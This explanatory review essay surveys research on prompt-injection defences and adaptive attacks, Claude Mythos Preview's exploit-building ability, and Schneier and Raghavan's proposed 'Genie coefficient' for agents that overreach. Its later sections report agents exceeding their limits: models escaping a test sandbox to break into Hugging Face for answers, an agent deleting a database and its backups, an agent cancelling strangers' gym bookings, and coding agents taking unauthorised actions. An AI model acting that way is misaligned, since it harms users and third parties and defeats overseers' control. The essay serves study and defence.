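
These results support the essays' doubts about familiar remedies. Spotlighting, which marks off text with delimiters, let through as few as 1 per cent of standard attacks on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to follow the user and ignore instructions in data, let through 2 per cent of standard attacks and 96 per cent of adaptive ones. Of four detectors, three failed more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent. But Nasr and colleagues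 tested whether each defence could be broken and gave their attackers ample computing power, so the figures do not show how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

A year later, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tried marking the tokens themselves. An LLM contains many attention heads, each of which calculates how much weight to give every earlier token. In their design, HoS, the software around the model labels the user's words as trusted and the output of tools as untrusted. Each head then learns a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each label. The weight of a token is proportional to

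gate × *e*^score,

where the score is the one the head would have used anyway. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and a planted line. Gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split from 50–50 to about 91–9. Other heads can keep reading the untrusted text, so the model can still answer questions about it.

Shilov and colleagues compared HoS with the SecAlign training method on the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B. They trained an attacking model by trial and error to write injections, and recorded the best result any attacker achieved against each target.

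| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Attack success, Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Score on a hard knowledge test with five worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| The same test, Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| Agent tasks completed on the AgentDyn benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

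The October 2025 essay's statement that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" is therefore no longer true. It was already too strong as a description of research, because Wu and colleagues had proposed adding a learned role marker to each token.

HoS has drawbacks, though. It nearly halved Llama's success on AgentDyn, although the model did about as well as before on the other agent benchmarks. With HoS, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 3 per cent of injections to the user instead of 11 per cent. Attackers with full access to the model still reached a 50 per cent success rate, using about three times as much computing as they needed against the undefended model. Someone also has to decide which sources to trust, because an agent installing a program, for example, ought to follow the instructions that come with it.

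Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove that no defence inside a standard LLM can be perfect. Their argument concerns how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − *TV*).

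*TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sets of representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With a *TV* of 0.9, even the best method is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The same word starts with the same representation whoever wrote it, so some overlap is certain at the input. Deeper in the model, where context has changed the representations, Pant and colleagues assumed an overlap without proving it, so their result does not fully justify the word "impossible".

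Their proof also does not cover systems designed to keep untrusted text away from decisions, for instance by having a program outside the model authorise each action. HoS is not such a system, because its gates reduce attention but never block it completely.

Microsoft researchers had already built a system with outside enforcement, FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to data and applies fixed rules to them. In the museum example, the page's text would get a low-integrity label, and so would a calendar title taken from it. A rule could then stop the agent from making a payment based on that title, however persuasive its wording. On AgentDojo, FIDES widened the range of tasks that an agent could complete securely. It is close to the integrity by architecture that the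 OODA essay called for five months later, though the essay did not discuss it. Like decoupling, FIDES relies on the structure of the system rather than on one part behaving well.

### Attacks that contain no instruction

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that labeling text as instructions or data does not show whether the text is true. Even when the two are separated, false data, such as the wrong opening hours, can corrupt what an agent does with its tools.

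*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) took the argument further. Its example was an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the agent's proper response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such claims will also refuse legitimate refunds.

They illustrated the difficulty with two situations that look identical to the agent, one honest and one fraudulent. If the agent acts with probability *p*, it carries out the fraud with probability *p* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. Reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. The agent can avoid this tradeoff only by getting more evidence, perhaps from a digital signature or by asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did not prove that such pairs always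 exist, since that depends on what an agent can check.

Their experiments support much of the drive-through essay. They told an email assistant to summarise messages without replying, then had another model write and revise emails to make a reply seem appropriate. The assistant replied in 96.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.67 per cent for the original emails. In a similar test, a Llama model with SecAlign training sent unauthorised replies to 85 to 88 per cent of emails, compared with 50 to 54 per cent for the version without it.

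Another test complicates the essay's claim that LLMs do not learn defences from repeated interactions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a limited job and then a request outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 per cent of these requests when it had seen no earlier exchanges, and 7.0 per cent after it had seen between one and ten legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent. The models did not learn permanently, but seeing legitimate requests first helped them recognise those outside the job.

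### Fast, smart and secure

If the trilemma were strict, smarter models would have to become slower or less secure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, but success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly related to robustness. The contest favoured attackers by showing them the agent's conversation in advance, though in most scenarios they also had to keep the attack out of the agent's final reply.

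A low success rate for a single attempt is less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. In a benchmark of especially strong attacks, covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63 per cent of the time with 100 attempts.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) reported that, on another benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on that benchmark. Schneier was more optimistic than either essay, commenting that preventing prompt injection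 is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

Reasoning for longer does not always make a model safer. When Anthropic tested browser agents without extra safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting and 17.8 per cent when it did not. For Opus 5 the rates were 3.7 and 4.3 per cent. Reasoning longer about a forged approval does not expose the forgery, but calling the department head would.

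The trilemma is therefore wrong as a rule that an agent can have only two of the three qualities. Models have become both more capable and harder to attack, and HoS adds only a small calculation to each attention score. The trilemma is easier to defend if "secure" means a guarantee. FIDES enforces firm rules by limiting what an agent may do with untrusted data, and checking a doubtful claim with a person takes time. Without a guarantee, even a low success rate matters when an attacker can reach many agents. On the benchmark, 0.2 per cent of single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at that rate an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would succeed with about 20. The drive-through essay's advice to ask a manager is still sound for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

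## Essays on AI hacking and over-literal AI agents, April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, mostly without human help. The company did not release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to give access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

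Raghavan and Schneier's essay on the model appeared in IEEE Spectrum on 26 April. Unlike their earlier essays on prompt injection, it dealt with AI as the attacker rather than the target.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. It built 181 working attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous flagship had built two, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Schneier and computer scientist David Lie on Schneier on Security.

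The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do any of these before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

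### Which systems are easiest to defend

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, called the model "a real but incremental step". They wrote that even if models from the previous year could have found the same flaws, models from five years earlier could not. They used the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for the tendency to overlook large changes that arrive in small steps, an idea they had already applied to online privacy. AISI's results fit the description of an incremental step, since Opus 4.6 already got halfway through the simulated attack on average.

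They did not expect AI to give attackers a permanent advantage. They thought the outcome for each system would depend on how easily its owners could confirm that a suspected flaw was real and patch it.

| Systems | Main difficulty | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, browsers, major Internet services | Flaws may be hard to find, but are easy to confirm and patch | Test and patch continuously |
| Fridges, thermostats, industrial equipment | Flaws are easy to find but hard or impossible to patch | Keep them behind a strict firewall that is itself kept up to date |
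| Large cloud platforms with thousands of interacting services | Flaws are easy to find in the code but hard to confirm in practice | Make activity traceable and give each part only the access it needs |

The first group would be the easiest to defend. Defensive AI agents could repeatedly test suspected flaws on a working copy of the system until only the real ones remained. Schneier and Raghavan thought defenders would "eventually, probably" benefit more than attackers, perhaps after a few years of constant hacks.

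A reader of Schneier on Security who signed as "somebody" objected that an AI that finds only some bugs favours attackers. If each side's model finds a random 1 per cent of a program's flaws, the defender will have fixed only about 1 per cent of those the attacker finds. The objection is weaker if both sides use similar models, because the models will tend to find the same flaws and the defender can look first.

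### Ottenheimer's criticism

Davi Ottenheimer, a security writer, co-wrote a 2025 essay on data integrity with Schneier, which is listed in Schneier on Security's *Essays Tagged "IEEE Spectrum"*. In flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Mythos as Valuable as a Firehose in a Blizzard*, Ottenheimer accused Schneier of joining the alarm over Mythos and then backing away from it. He cited Schneier's response to a test by the security company Aisle. Aisle had given eight small, cheap models the code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight detected it. According to Ottenheimer, Schneier dismissed this result on 13 April because small models would produce too many false alarms, then admitted two weeks later that nobody knew Mythos's own false-alarm rate. Ottenheimer saw the phrase "incremental step" in the 2026 IEEE Spectrum essay as part of the same retreat.

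Ottenheimer was right that Schneier had helped write an early report urging organisations to prepare, but wrong about most of the rest. In his 13 April post, *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play" and cited Aisle's result as evidence that the problem went beyond one model. A reader, Medo, raised the objection about false alarms in the comments. Schneier and Lie's essay on Mythos's unknown false-alarm rate came out the day after the post (Schneier on Security, *Essays*, 2026).

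Ottenheimer's stronger argument was that companies already know about more flaws than they can fix, so finding them faster mainly lengthens the queue. Flyingpenguin cited a report by the security company Edgescan that 45.4 per cent of the flaws found in large enterprises were still unpatched a year later. The IEEE Spectrum essay had sorted systems mainly by whether owners can patch them, and this figure shows how often they fail to do so. The gap between being able to patch and actually patching matters less for phones and browsers, which usually update themselves, than for a company's internal software.

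Neither Schneier nor Raghavan appears to have replied, but Schneier became more pessimistic about patching. According to the April post, finding flaws in order to fix them is easier for AI than finding and exploiting them. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 8 May 2026), Schneier wrote that many patchable systems never get patched and that "finding and exploiting is easier than finding and fixing". Schneier still expected defenders to gain the advantage in the long run.

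### The Genie coefficient

In July 2026 Raghavan and Schneier turned to AI agents that do harm while carrying out an ordinary request, with no attacker involved. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* proposed a measure of the gap between what a user meant and what an AI did. The measure's name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The essay appeared in IEEE Spectrum, although Schneier's essay list credits The Guardian.

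Requests always leave things out. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't specify that it shouldn't be raw beans or a stranger's cup. People fill the gaps from shared experience, or they ask. When Siri or Alexa misunderstood a request, the result was usually only annoying. Schneier and Raghavan argued that the danger had grown because of the harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools and controls how freely it can use them. Simon Willison, for example, asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. The agent found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot software and started a local web server, none of which Willison had requested.

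They described two kinds of genie. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, takes the request literally and does the wrong thing. It might change the user's phone number when asked to deal with spam calls. A golem genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, does the right thing but harms whatever is in its way. It might pose as millions of buyers when asked to buy a concert ticket, crowding everyone else out of the queue. A single task can go wrong in both ways. Neither category includes plain mistakes, such as fetching figures for the wrong quarter, or prompt injection.

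The test for both kinds is whether the system did what a reasonable person would have understood the request to mean. Courts apply a similar standard to people, and Schneier and Raghavan accepted that applying it to AI would require human judgement.

### Building and scoring the test

Their proposed benchmark would put an agent in a walled-off copy of a real system, with real tools that it could misuse. Each task would contain a tempting shortcut or misreading that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. Testers could give the same request in several contexts, each with a different sensible response. They would also run the same model in harnesses with different amounts of freedom, to find out which limits restrain it.

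Schneier and Raghavan asked for separate and combined scores for the two kinds of genie but gave no formula. The scores would be based on an agent's worst behaviour and weighted by the harm each failure would cause. Ten invented scores for each of two agents show why Schneier and Raghavan did not want a simple average. A score of 0 means the agent did what the user meant, and 100 means catastrophic harm.

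| Agent | Scores on ten tasks | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 90 | 9 | 90 |
| B | 10, 10, 15, 5, 10, 10, 15, 5, 10, 10 | 10 | 15 |

Agent A has the better average, but its one failure might be a deleted customer database, while B's are all minor annoyances.

Scoring by the worst result has its own problem, which the essay does not discuss. The more often testers run an agent, the more likely they are to see a rare failure. If an agent does something disastrous in 1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10 per cent in ten runs (1 − 0.99^10) and about 99 per cent in 500. Worst scores are therefore comparable only between agents that have been run the same number of times. Someone would also have to choose the weights, for instance by deciding how many unwanted calendar entries are as bad as one deleted database.

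An agent could get a perfect genie score by refusing every task or asking endless questions, so Schneier and Raghavan wanted testers to measure the agent's useful work as well.

### The Guardian and Lawfare essays

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters off. Schneier and Raghavan used this as the main example in their Guardian essay of 28 July, which Schneier reposted as *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*. They argued that filters for bad instructions cannot prevent such behaviour, "because the instructions were fine".

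The example is less ordinary than a flight booking because the task itself was to hack. The incident also exposed a practical weakness in the proposed benchmark, which would tempt capable agents to misbehave inside a sealed copy of a real system. Clive Robinson, commenting on the IEEE Spectrum essay, cited the incident as evidence that testers would fail to keep such copies sealed.

The Guardian essay also noted that the Chinese company Moonshot had warned that its latest model might show "excessive proactiveness", and that AISI had begun tracking how often models cheat in evaluations. Schneier and Raghavan wanted to use the Genie coefficient to track progress, and hoped that AI companies would compete on it as they do on other benchmarks. They predicted improvement because models had become better at resisting prompt injection. But resistance to prompt injection is easier to measure, because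 a program can often check whether an injected instruction made an agent send an email, whereas someone has to decide what a user meant before an agent can be scored on the Genie coefficient.

*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), published by Lawfare on 2 September for a general audience, added two incidents to the OpenAI one. In April, an agent that ran into trouble during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. In a case reported in August, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The gym agent was plainly a golem genie. The database case is less clear, because an agent that wrecks a system while trying to fix a problem may simply have made a mistake, and the July essay had excluded mistakes.

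Most of the Lawfare essay is about power. Raghavan and Schneier read the old stories as warnings against the belief that anyone can control the world by describing what they want. They wrote that kings and chief executives had long set goals with surprising results, and that AI now carries out such goals faster and with fewer people having to agree. Laws, unions, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier technologies, usually after avoidable damage. They argued that people therefore don't need technical training to have a say in AI, just as they can hold a view on drug prices without studying molecular biology.

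### Existing tests of unintended behaviour

The IEEE Spectrum essay opens with the claim that no major benchmark measures whether AI does what a user means. The Guardian essay makes the stronger claim that "there is nothing" that scores this, which was wrong when it appeared. Schneier and Raghavan had themselves mentioned benchmarks for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task, and for unpredictable customer-support agents. They had also cited a study in which models under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. They had complained that nothing tied this research together.

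*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), released two months before the proposal, came close to a test for golem genies. It used 500 harmless programming scenarios, each with a record of what the user had authorised, and counted the agent's unauthorised actions whether or not it finished the job. The tests covered four agent products and six underlying models in about 7,500 runs. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. Agents in permissive harnesses also overstepped much more often than those in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. These results support Schneier and Raghavan's view that the harness matters as well as the model. But the benchmark covers only programming and does not test whether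 the agent understood the request.

Several benchmarks released after the essays cover other parts of the proposal. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, separates what an agent can infer about its user from what it can learn only by asking. Agents lose marks for ordering a game controller incompatible with the user's console, and also for asking about every detail. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) introduced TRACE, a method for changing parts of a harness and recording how the agent's behaviour changes.

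The more cautious claim is therefore better supported. Researchers had built tests for parts of the problem, but there is no sign of a widely used benchmark that covers both kinds of genie across several fields and weights failures by the harm they cause.

### Who would judge, and could developers cheat?

Under a reasonable-person standard, someone has to decide what is reasonable. The IEEE Spectrum essay acknowledges that people misunderstand each other more when they differ in age, culture or background, so a panel of judges from one country might mark down an agent that served a user in another country well.

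*PersonaCUABench* (2026) uses simulated users with different profiles, each of whom rates how well the agent met their own request. Separate scores cover, among other things, whether the agent noticed what the user had left unsaid. But the simulated users see only the conversation, the final answer and the open browser tabs before they rate their satisfaction. The user in the gym case might have been very satisfied on that evidence. Golem genies often harm other people, so a judge also needs to see what the agent did along the way.

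The question of judgement would matter even more in court. Schneier and Raghavan suggested that users should answer for the plain intent of a request, and that if the AI betrays the request's reasonable meaning, this should count as the AI's misbehaviour. They did not say who would then pay for the damage. Chris Heinz, a reader, objected that people who choose an unreliable tool should bear the consequences, like a builder who uses substandard steel. Under the Guardian essay, a reader called Lambda described a harder case, in which a million people each give their computers an instruction with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a hack. About one hack will result, but the owner of that computer will have had no criminal intent and may be unable to pay. Lambda raised the possibility of compulsory insurance.

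Developers could probably game a simple version of the score. *DelegationBench* (2026) has agents choose whether to act, ask first or request missing information, and compares their choices with those of human annotators. To test that method, its designers wrote a three-line rule that looked only for certain words and phrases. The rule agreed with the annotators in 69.1 per cent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models did.

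The trick was detectable from the benchmark's matched pairs, scenarios that differ in a detail that ought to matter, such as how much is at stake. The rule gave different decisions in only 9 of 48 pairs, or 19 per cent, while the models did so in 46 to 71 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more than any other model did, yet it acted just as often when the stakes changed. Giving the same request in several contexts, as Schneier and Raghavan suggest, would provide a similar check. A developer could still train a model on pairs like these, so testers would need to keep some secret and replace them regularly.

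Nobody appears to have built the Genie coefficient itself. *Genie Coefficient*, an entry in Ministry of Testing's glossary for software testers, describes it as a proposed metric. As of 25 October 2026, Schneier's essay list includes essays written with other co-authors after the Lawfare essay of 2 September, but none with Raghavan.
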